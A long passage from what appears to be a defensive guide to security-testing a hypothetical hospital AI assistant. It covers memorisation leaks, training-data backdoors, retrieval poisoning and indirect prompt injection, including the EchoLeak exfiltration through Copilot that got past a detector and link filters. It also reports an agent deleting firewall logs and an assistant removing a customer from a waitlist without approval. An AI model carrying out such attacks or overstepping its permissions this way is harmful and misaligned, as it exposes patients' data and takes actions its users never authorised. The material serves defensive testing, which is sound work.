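Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, that the model stays the same, and that the testers recognise every success. A hundred repetitions of one prompt give a bound for that prompt only. Testers learn less about hostile input in general from ten prompts repeated ten times each than from 100 different prompts.

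Real attacks can differ greatly from these assumptions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes experiments that used indirect prompt injection to try to make an assistant carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had carried an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have made success virtually certain. But the tasks differed widely in difficulty, which an average conceals. Suppose an attacker has ten goals and an average success rate of 10%. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance, 25 attempts at each goal will achieve about nine of them. If attacks on one goal always succeed and attacks on the others never do, the same number of attempts will achieve only one. Testers should therefore report results for each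 goal separately.

The testers' figures are too optimistic if an attacker adapts. Such an attacker changes the input after each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The 3% bound covers only attacks like those the testers tried. CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a model from October 2024, while the strongest new attack, developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. Testers need time to revise their attacks, and their report should state how many hours they worked and how many attempts they made.

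Suppliers' published rates need similar care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, while the other had one. Repetition alone can produce a high rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an older Meta model 50 times each, with the randomness set high, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. They also note that many of these supposedly harmful requests were harmless, which inflates the rate. The hospital can learn little from a supplier's figure of 2% unless it knows how many tries were made and what counted as a success.

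The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, makes mistakes as well. On average,

measured rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If an attack never works but the judge raises false alarms 2% of the time, the testers will record about two successes in every 100 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's mix of false alarms and missed successes differs between them. The hospital's testers can limit these errors by reading every output the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

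### Memorised letters and membership inference

Memorisation covers specific facts from the training data as well as exact wording. Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in that data. For example, an attacker who already has a letter might notice that the model assigns its wording an unusually high probability. Even if the model never repeats the letter, this could reveal that the person it is about had been a patient at the hospital. Testers take equal numbers of letters from inside and outside the training set and see how often they can tell them apart. Guessing would be right about half the time. The test is much harder to run if the interface does not return probabilities.

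Memorisation is a realistic concern for a hospital. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale to suggest diagnoses. They found 3,192 identifiers from the records in 10,000 outputs, including 901 names. When they tracked the training of a related medical model, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh. Stopping training when the model was most accurate would therefore not have prevented memorisation.

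Some apparent leaks are guesses, especially of common names. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. They gave the models the text just before a patient's name and checked whether the models produced the name. Models without fine-tuning also produced many names that occurred in the summaries, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number for the larger models. Without a comparison, testers could blame the hospital's letters for names that the original model would have produced anyway. They can run the same prompts on the untuned model, or give the tuned model prompts from letters that were not in its training set.

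The result also depends on what the attacker already knows. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) tested this on a model extensively further trained on 378,035 clinical notes, comparing patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not. Given only facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. Given a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, it repeated training text in 95.9% of its outputs. Those outputs also separated patients by whether their records showed an abortion (AUC 0.91) or HIV (AUC 0.82).

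Such details often appear in appointment reminders, which the hospital's assistant will send. The hospital should expect lower rates than these, because Ronaghi and colleagues set out to estimate an upper limit on the harm. They trained their model on several years of patients' full records and included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They also found that 36% of the matching text was standard wording, such as section headings. An attacker learns nothing about a patient from this wording, so testers who count every matching phrase will overstate the leak.

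### Copying the model through its interface

Someone without access to a model's weights can copy much of its behaviour through model extraction, which involves sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. OWASP has one test for extraction through an application and another for theft during development.

To estimate how easy extraction would be, testers find out how many requests one account can make before a limit or an alarm stops it. They also check whether the interface returns probabilities, which make each answer more useful for training a copy. With the supplier's permission, they can train a small copy on a few thousand answers and measure how often its answers match the original's on new inputs.

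A supplier could lose a large investment if someone collected its model's answers and trained a copy on them. The hospital has less to lose if someone else can draft letters in its style. An attacker could still practise attacks on the copy, as on a stolen model, and the copy might learn any patient details in the collected answers. Checking the request limits and alarms is probably enough for the hospital, unless the limits turn out to be loose.

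### The flaw in the hospital's model

In the invented example, the testers look for memorised text through the hosted interface. Before fine-tuning, the hospital set aside some letters that the supplier never received. The testers draw 200 letters at random from the 20,000 in the tuning set and pair each with a set-aside letter from the same ward and year. For each letter, they write three prompts that assume different amounts of prior knowledge and run each prompt ten times.

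An attempt succeeds if the output contains a fact from the letter that was not in the prompt, is not standard wording, and is specific enough to identify the patient or reveal something private. Two reviewers compare every suspected leak with the original letter. These are the invented results, with 2,000 outputs behind each cell:

| What the prompt contains | Tuning letters that leaked, out of 200 | Set-aside letters with a match, out of 200 |
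|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and reason for admission | 0 | 0 |
| Name, date of birth, discharge date, ward and consultant | 6 (14 outputs) | 0 |
| First 50 words of the letter | 19 (62 outputs) | 1 (1 output) |

The match for a set-aside letter must have been a guess, because the model had never seen that letter. The 19 leaks from the tuning set are too many to explain by guessing. With the opening words as the prompt, the attack success rate is 62 out of 2,000, or 3.1% per attempt. The share of letters that leaked, 9.5%, is a better basis for estimating how many patients are at risk, because ten outputs from the same letter are not independent. Since the sample was random, the testers can calculate a 95% range of about 6% to 14%, or roughly 1,200 to 2,900 of the 20,000 letters. The zero in the first row has an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, so up to 300 letters could still be at risk under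 that test.

The testers report the finding as "The fine-tuned model sometimes repeats identifiable text from past letters" and attach the counts and prompts. They rate its severity high because anyone who can send the model a prompt could try the attack, and the details in the second row could come from an ordinary appointment reminder. The hospital's head of clinical informatics owns the finding, although the supplier will have to do some of the work.

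In 12 of the 19 letters, the repeated text included a direct identifier, such as an address or a relative's name. The other seven leaked combinations of details, such as a rare operation, a small village and an unusual job. Software that only removes names and addresses would have missed these. When Li and colleagues reviewed 200 outputs by hand, they also found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details outside the standard definition of an identifier.

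A filter that compares each draft with the old letters and blocks long matches would be a quick remedy, but it would miss paraphrases. The testers recommend withdrawing the tuned model and preparing the letters again. Staff would remove identifiers and combinations of details that could reveal who a patient is, and delete passages that doctors had copied from one letter to the next. Ronaghi and colleagues cite research showing that models are more likely to memorise repeated text. But removing repetition is unlikely to be enough, because Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it.

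The supplier would then tune a fresh copy of its original model rather than train the leaking one further, because further training can leave memorised text in place. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, up to 87% of the passages a model had memorised in earlier medical training remained after fine-tuning on a new task.

The supplier may also offer differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. On the German discharge summaries, it cut the number of matching names by more than 60%, the largest reduction that Szep and colleagues measured. But training was unstable, and methods applied after fine-tuning gave more consistent results. Instead of fine-tuning, the hospital could put a few fictitious sample letters in the prompt. If clinicians find the resulting drafts almost as good, this is the safest choice, because the model would have no past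 letters to repeat.

If the hospital does tune the model again, it can add some fictitious letters to the new set, and testing for leaks of those letters would expose no real patient. The testers should also draw a larger sample of real letters and agree on the pass mark in advance. If none of 1,000 sampled letters leaked, the upper bound on the leak rate would be about 0.3%, or 60 of the 20,000 letters, for the kinds of prompt they tried.

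## Assessing the data

The 20,000 past letters are only one of the hypothetical hospital assistant's data stores. For each store, the assessor asks who can write to it, who can read it, and what the system assumes about its contents.

| Data | Who can write to it | Who can read it | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's training data | Anyone whose text the supplier collects, including people who post on the web | Supplier's staff; users, where the model has memorised it | Hostile text is too rare to matter |
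| Fine-tuning data (past letters) | Doctors who wrote the letters; records staff who chose them | Records staff; supplier | The letters are genuine and correct |
| Retrieval store (notes, PDFs and their embeddings) | Ward staff; outside clinics; engineers | Anyone whose request matches a passage, unless a filter prevents it | The passage is true and current, and this user may read it |
| Conversation memory | Users; the model | The same user later, or others if the application confuses accounts | Earlier statements were true and came from this user |
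| Logs | The application; administrators | Engineers; security staff; sometimes an outside monitoring company | The record is complete and unaltered |

Conversation memory is text from earlier exchanges that the application saves and adds to later prompts. If somebody borrows a patient's phone and reports a false allergy, the assistant may still be using that false information a month later. The copies of patient notes in the logs often have weaker protection than the originals.

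An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Software calculates one for every passage in the index and one for each request, then returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. A common measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists treated as vectors. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage, whether it is true, or whether the person asking may read it. Both flaws in the hospital's index come from relying on this score alone.

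OWASP's *Development-time threats* advises organisations to protect a retrieval store as they protect training data, because both control how the model behaves. Google similarly describes data as taking over part of the role of code. However, more people may be able to change a system's data than its code. For example, a hospital might let two engineers change its code but let 40 clinics add documents to its retrieval store.

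### Poisoning the training data

To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and the behaviour that should follow it. They write examples that contain both and get them into the training set. OWASP lists several ways to do this, including altering data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, and entering false data into a live system that later trains on its own records. The model learns from the planted examples along with the rest, so it works normally until the trigger appears in a prompt. An attacker can also poison the data to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, but normal tests are more likely to reveal this.

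Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That made large models look safer, because even a small percentage of their data is a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this assumption. The paper was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

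The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It did not work reliably at any model size with 100 documents, but it worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

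Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The hospital should therefore ask how many of the 20,000 letters one person could have planted. A doctor who writes five letters a week produces 250 in about a year, but nobody has established how many poisoned letters it would take to plant a harmful behaviour in a model that drafts discharge letters.

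Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, rather than writing enough of them.

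Two follow-ups from 2026 address these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted web comment would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived developers' filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. This would be a lot of work by hand, but it is feasible with automated software.

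*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harmful action. The researchers poisoned only the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A single training run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4%. The gibberish experiment produced a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, so 250 is not a general threshold.

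The follow-up studies reach conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and after clean fine-tuning their larger models retained a smaller share of the effect. The studies differed in behaviours, measures and later training, so neither shows what would happen in a commercial model many times larger. The hospital can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can ask where the data came from and how the supplier screened them, and it can limit what the assistant can do.

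### Poisoning a retrieval store

To poison a retrieval store, an attacker writes a passage that resembles an expected request and contains a false answer, then gets it into the store. The software embeds it like any other passage. When a user makes a matching request, the search returns the planted passage, the application adds it to the prompt, and the model uses it in the answer.

The attack needs no retraining because the false information is in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. It can start working minutes after the software indexes the document. Removing the document ends its direct influence on new requests, but letters or saved conversations that already repeat the false answer can still influence them.

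In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), adding just five planted texts per target question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that the attack works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. That protects common facts better than rare ones. The index may hold dozens of passages about a drug's usual dose but only one report from the clinic that examined a patient's hip, so a single false report could easily go uncontradicted.

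Old documents can do similar damage without an attacker. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents overrode GPT-5.5's answers on 74 of 83 medical items, but on only 12 of 46 legal ones. The assessor should therefore check whether the index removes or labels superseded guidelines.

Automatic detectors of planted passages raise many false alarms. The one in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 13% when the search returned five documents. With ten documents, it caught 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 58%. If the lower rate applied to the hospital's requests, about one legitimate request in eight would trigger an alarm, and staff would probably start ignoring the alarms.

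### How copied documents lose their access rights

The hospital's record system checks permissions whenever someone opens a patient's notes. The indexing software reads the notes through its own account, which has access to every ward, and copies the text into the index. Unless it also copies the permissions, the index has no record of who may read each passage. The search usually runs under the application's account as well, so a note that only the cardiology team could open becomes available to any user whose question resembles it. Kressel and colleagues cite the Bell–LaPadula model, an old security rule that sensitive information should not flow into a less secure environment. Copying restricted notes into a shared index breaks this rule even without an attack.

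The safest place for the check is the database, which can exclude forbidden passages before it ranks the others. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a 2026 survey, concludes that checking late in the process is far riskier. It cites a system in which moving the check into the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Those numbers are weak evidence by themselves, because 1,000 queries are too few to rule out a 0.2% leak rate. A stronger reason to put the check in the database is that passages excluded there cannot reach the prompt.

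Even this check depends on accurate labels. The survey mentions retrieval defences that remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels. In a hospital, labels also become wrong through normal events, such as when a patient moves to another ward.

Permission to read each document doesn't guarantee that the output is safe to share. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless fragments from several documents into something sensitive, and recommends checking permissions again before the passages enter the prompt. Safety also depends on who receives the output. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to emails from various senders. The hospital's assistant has a similar problem when it writes to a patient, because a clinician may be allowed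 to read notes about the patient's relatives that the patient is not allowed to see.

### Testing the data

Lineage is the record of where data came from and what happened to it afterwards. The assessor picks perhaps 50 tuning letters and 50 index passages at random and traces each one back to its author, its source document and the person who approved its use. The assessor reports any passage with no traceable source as a finding, even if its contents are correct. The assessor also traces some source documents forwards, which can reveal unlisted copies. OWASP recommends recording the version, origin, processing steps and a hash for each dataset.

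Testers can use marked documents to trace where data actually travel. They create a harmless document about a fictitious patient, containing a phrase that occurs nowhere else, and submit the document by a normal route. They then search for the phrase in the index, the assistant's answers, conversation memory, logs and any data sent to the supplier. Each entry route needs its own phrase so that testers can tell which route a leaked copy came through.

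To check access rights, the testers send the same queries from an account in each role and compare the results with a list they wrote beforehand of the patients each account may see. They inspect the retrieved passages as well as the final answers, since the model may leave a forbidden passage out of one answer and include it in the next. The test accounts should include those of a clerk who changed wards the day before and an employee who has left.

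To test deletion, the testers remove a marked document from the source system. They then look for its passages and embeddings in the index, and for the phrase that marks it in saved answers, conversation memory and logs. Backups may legitimately keep the document for a fixed period, so the testers restore a backup in an isolated environment and check that the software deletes the document again before anyone can search for it. Deleting a letter from the tuning set does not remove what the model has already memorised from it.

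The testers alter one letter in a copy of the tuning set to see whether anyone notices. As with model files, the hospital can compare the set's hash with an approved value stored separately. An index changes throughout the day, so it needs a hash for each document and a record of who added or changed it. OWASP also recommends keeping earlier versions so that staff can restore them. These measures don't detect a letter that was already false when the hospital calculated the first hash.

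Statistical checks can pick out letters that differ from the rest, but OWASP warns that skilled attackers make planted examples look normal and that the checks may reject rare, valid ones. In a hospital, the unusual letters are often about patients with rare diseases, so a reviewer should read these letters before anyone deletes them.

### Triggers that testers cannot guess

These tests cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years, and the real trigger might be longer. Trying a phrase close to the trigger may not expose the backdoor either, because the models that Souly and colleagues backdoored generally behaved normally when a phrase only resembled the trigger.

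Ordinary quality tests can fail to reveal poisoned training data. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a medical experiment by Alber and colleagues in which replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8% but left the benchmark scores unchanged. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospital staff may later mistake a hidden fault caused by the training data for an attack on the live system.

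Testers can still try plausible triggers, such as the names of the hospital's wards, clinics and drugs. This is worthwhile because the folder-name trigger in the agent experiment also worked with folder names that weren't in the poisoned documents. But if testers find no trigger, they have learned little about the ones they didn't try. Checking the output is more useful here because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical statements with a database of established relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, although about 19% of the alarms were false. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out.

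### The flaws in the hospital's index

In the invented example, the testers load records of fictitious patients from six wards into a copy of the system. They write 50 queries that a clerk on the orthopaedic ward might ask, and list the patients that each answer may mention. When they run the queries from the clerk's account, 6 of the 50 answers include patients from other wards. For example, the answer to a query about who needs a wound check next week names three patients from general surgery.

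The search ignores the user's identity. When the testers repeat the queries from a surgeon's account and from an account with no ward, it returns identical passages each time. The 88% figure therefore does not mean that the permissions work 88% of the time. Most of the other 44 queries named an orthopaedic patient, whose own notes were the best match. When the testers use the clerk's account to search by name for a fictitious patient on the psychiatric ward, they receive that patient's notes, so a clerk could look up almost anyone.

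The testers report that the index ignores ward-level permissions, and they rate the severity high. The manager of the hospital's software team owns the finding. The engineers need to label every passage with the patient's current ward and care team, update the labels when the patient moves, and make the database exclude forbidden passages before ranking. If the search chose the best five passages before removing forbidden ones, a clerk might get an empty answer even though permitted passages existed. A passage without a label should stay hidden. The retest repeats the 50 queries and adds cases for a patient who changed wards that morning, a clerk whose access has ended, and a passage without a label.

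The other finding concerns the outside clinics. The testers send a marked PDF from an address that belongs to no clinic. The PDF gives a false dose of a blood thinner for a fictitious patient. Twenty minutes later, the PDF's text is in the index with no sign that it came from outside, and the assistant's draft letter for that patient repeats the dose. The clinician's signature offers limited protection, because a clinician who checks the draft against the retrieved passages will find that they agree.

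*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking the provenance of retrieved content and isolating it. For the hospital, that means holding each outside PDF in a separate store until the software has verified the sender and a member of staff has matched the document to a patient. The passage keeps a label naming the clinic, and the clinician sees this label beside the draft. A verified sender can still send false information, especially if someone has broken into the clinic's systems, so the software should also flag any dose that differs from the hospital's own notes. In the retest, PDFs from an unknown address and from an address that imitates a real clinic's should stay out of the index. A PDF from a real clinic's account with a conflicting dose should produce a warning before the clinician signs.

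## Assessing the application and its tools

In the invented hospital example, the PDF with the false dose affected only a draft, which a clinician could still correct. A message to a patient is harder to take back, and the application sends it. The application assembles the model's input, so it determines whose text reaches the model. It also acts on the output, by displaying a letter or calling a tool. It holds the credentials, the keys and passwords for the booking and messaging systems. The model has no credentials and can only produce text, so an attacker who controls that text still needs the application to act on it.

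### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Databases have had a similar problem for nearly 30 years. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a command written in SQL, a database language, and the database runs part of the input as a command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command with placeholders and supplying the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command.

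Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The system prompt, the clinician's request and the clinic's PDF reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no built-in distinction between commands and material to read. Developers can put labels around the PDF's text or train the model to prioritize the system prompt. Both make attacks harder, but the labels are more tokens in the same stream, and training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text, as the *IH-Challenge* results showed. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

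David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them.

If an attacker can sometimes choose what the model writes, the application has to treat the model's output as untrusted input, and ordinary software outside the model must decide which actions are allowed. David C suggests estimating the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

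Under this rule, the hospital's assistant could not message anyone while it was working from a clinic's PDF, because the clinic has no right to message the hospital's patients. The hospital could keep the feature by splitting the work. The model that reads PDFs would draft letters and have no tools. The clinician would start each message with a separate button, and ordinary software would fill in the date and place of the appointment.

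### Indirect prompt injection in real products

Microsoft's red team describes attacks by their actor, weakness and impact, among other elements. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer who sends the user an email with hidden instructions. The weakness is that the model struggles to distinguish those instructions from the material it should summarise, so it puts the scammer's link in the summary. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data if the user clicks it.

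In the hospital's case, the actor is anyone who can get a PDF into the index, the weakness is the same, and the impact depends on what the assistant can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways it could happen.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could obtain internal data by sending an employee one email with hidden instructions, without the employee clicking anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send some of the data to an outside server. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that the attack got past a detector of injected instructions,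 a filter on outgoing links and a restriction on which sites the interface could load content from.

Aim Security reported the problem privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and images from incoming content, and a reported option to keep outside messages out of the material Copilot works from in some situations. This option makes Copilot less useful, but it doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording.

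*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the product that EchoLeak affected. Like EchoLeak, the earlier attack began with an email. It could expose data from the user's inbox, but only if the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from a production system is therefore too broad.

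Published severity scores for such flaws can differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT Deep Research, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case, the data left from the provider's servers, so a customer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. The hospital should therefore ask whether its supplier's model can browse the web or call other services from the supplier's side, and have these functions switched off if the assistant doesn't need them.

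### Output handling

Testers can check how the application handles model output by replacing the model with a short program that returns text they choose. They then don't have to persuade a model to misbehave, and they can repeat the test exactly after a repair.

At the hospital, the substitute program might return a letter containing a link and an image from an outside address. The clinician's screen should not load the image or make the link clickable. The program might also return a booking at a clinic that doesn't exist, a message with a phone number that isn't in the patient's record, or a letter 100 pages long. The application should reject each of these or show the clinician a clear warning. Testers also check that no other program runs the output as code, although a conventional penetration test covers much of that.

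The simplest repair is often to remove a feature. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. Discharge letters rarely need live links, so the hospital would lose little by doing the same.

The official rankings are a poor guide to how much time these tests deserve. OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for language-model applications, which draws on thousands of real incidents, ranks excessive agency third (OWASP, 2026). This is the risk that a system has more power to act than it needs. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists improper output handling last. But in EchoLeak, data left through the output, so a system that handles confidential records needs these tests regardless of the rankings.

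### Testing a permission without the model

The result of a test run through the model depends on both whether the model attempts a forbidden action and whether the tool allows it. If the model doesn't attempt the action, the testers don't learn what the tool would have done. They can find out by calling the tool directly with the assistant's credentials.

The testers begin by listing every operation the credentials might allow, including ones the assistant never uses. Booking software, for example, often has a function for cancelling appointments in bulk. For each operation, they write down which calls should succeed and which should fail under the hospital's rules. They then make the calls in a test copy of the system with fictitious patients and compare the results with the list. The list must include some permitted calls, because a broken tool that rejects everything would otherwise appear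 secure. The testers also check the receiving system after each rejected call, because software can return an error after making the change.

Calling the tools directly gives clearer evidence than conversing with the model. If the model declines 100 requests to message the wrong patient, such requests could still succeed 3% of the time. If ordinary code checks the recipient, one rejected call usually shows that the same call will be rejected until somebody changes the code or settings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from six cyber security agencies in five countries, warns that existing tests of AI agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real use, which is another reason to test the tools directly.

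The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if software checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Testers can open a session, make a call that relies on the user's access to a ward, remove that access and repeat the call, which should now fail.

### Whose identity an action runs under

Many applications call their tools through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than a person. If that account has permissions the user lacks, the user may be able to use them through the application. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives an update agent broad write access to company devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

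To test whether the user's identity reaches the tool, the testers have a clerk and a consultant make the same request through the assistant, then check the tool's log. If the log shows only the service account for both requests, the tool probably cannot apply different rules to the two users. An investigator would also struggle to find out who was behind a harmful action.

Running every action under the user's own identity solves only part of the problem, because a hidden instruction could then use all of a consultant's powers. A safer rule is

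allowed actions = user's rights ∩ assistant's rights ∩ needs of the current task

where ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. A consultant may have the right to message 300 patients, and the assistant may have the right to send appointment messages. While the consultant is working on the hip patient's letter, however, the task requires a message to one patient, so the tool should reject the other 299. Testers need at least one forbidden call for each of the three sets, since a tool may check the user's rights and ignore the task.

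### Confirmation steps

Some permitted actions should still require a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that system designers or operators, not the AI agent, should decide when approval is necessary, especially for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Harm can occur even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) later highlighted a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. The hospital's booking tool could do similar harm if it moved one patient's appointment to make room for another's.

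Testers try to bypass the approval by calling the tool without one, reusing an approval, and changing the recipient or the text after the clinician has approved the message. All of these calls should fail, so each approval must apply to only one exact action.

The assessors also check what the clinician sees before approving a message. The screen should show the actual recipient and text that the tool will receive, because the model's summary could be wrong or manipulated by an attacker. If clinicians must approve dozens of harmless actions a day, many will stop reading them. The hospital might therefore let the software send standard reminders automatically and require approval only for messages that contain medical advice.

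### Sessions, limits and logs

Session separation keeps one conversation from affecting another. Two testers log in at the same time as different clinicians, and each enters a different made-up phrase. Neither phrase should appear in the other tester's session. On a ward, the testers should also try a shared computer, logging out as one clinician and in as another. The same clinician may also move from one patient to the next without closing the window, and the first patient's details must not end up in the second patient's letter.

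To test rate and cost limits, testers gradually increase the number of requests from one account until something stops them. They also try a single request that makes the assistant call its tools repeatedly. Because these tests also put load on the supplier's servers, the supplier has to agree to them beforehand. A spending limit protects the budget, but if it shuts the assistant down for everyone, an attacker can interrupt the service by deliberately reaching the limit. Separate limits for each user reduce this risk.

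Limits on tools also reduce the harm from a successful attack. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant send a message every six seconds. It would send 4,800 messages over an eight-hour night. A limit of 30 an hour would hold the total to 240, and an alarm at the first blocked message might let someone stop the attack much sooner.

Logs should record rejected tool calls as well as successful ones. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed calls can reveal an attack early. To test the logs, someone who took no part in the other tests tries to use them to reconstruct one message: who made the request, which passages the model read, what it proposed, who approved it and what the tool sent. The testers also make several forbidden calls and see whether anyone responds to the alarm. The assistant's credentials must not allow it to change or delete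 the logs.

### Additional tests for agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, often with little supervision. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) divides an agent's weaknesses into those it inherits from its model and those that appear only when developers add memory, tools or communication with other agents. Testing the model alone cannot find the second kind.

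*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is OWASP's 2026 list of ten risks for agents. The table pairs each risk with a possible test for the hospital assistant.

| Risk in OWASP's list | Test for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Plant instructions in a PDF and in a patient's reply, and see whether the assistant acts on them |
| Tool misuse | Request permitted actions in harmful numbers, such as cancelling every appointment on a ward |
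| Identity and privilege abuse | Call each tool directly with the assistant's credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Alter an outside tool's description in a test copy, and see whether the application still accepts the tool |
| Unexpected code execution | Confirm that the assistant has no way to run code |
| Memory and context poisoning | Plant a false statement in one session and look for its effects in later ones |
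| Insecure communication between agents | Send forged and repeated messages |
| Cascading failures | Make one component return a wrong result, and see how far the error spreads |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Show clinicians some persuasive but wrong approval requests, and count how many they approve |
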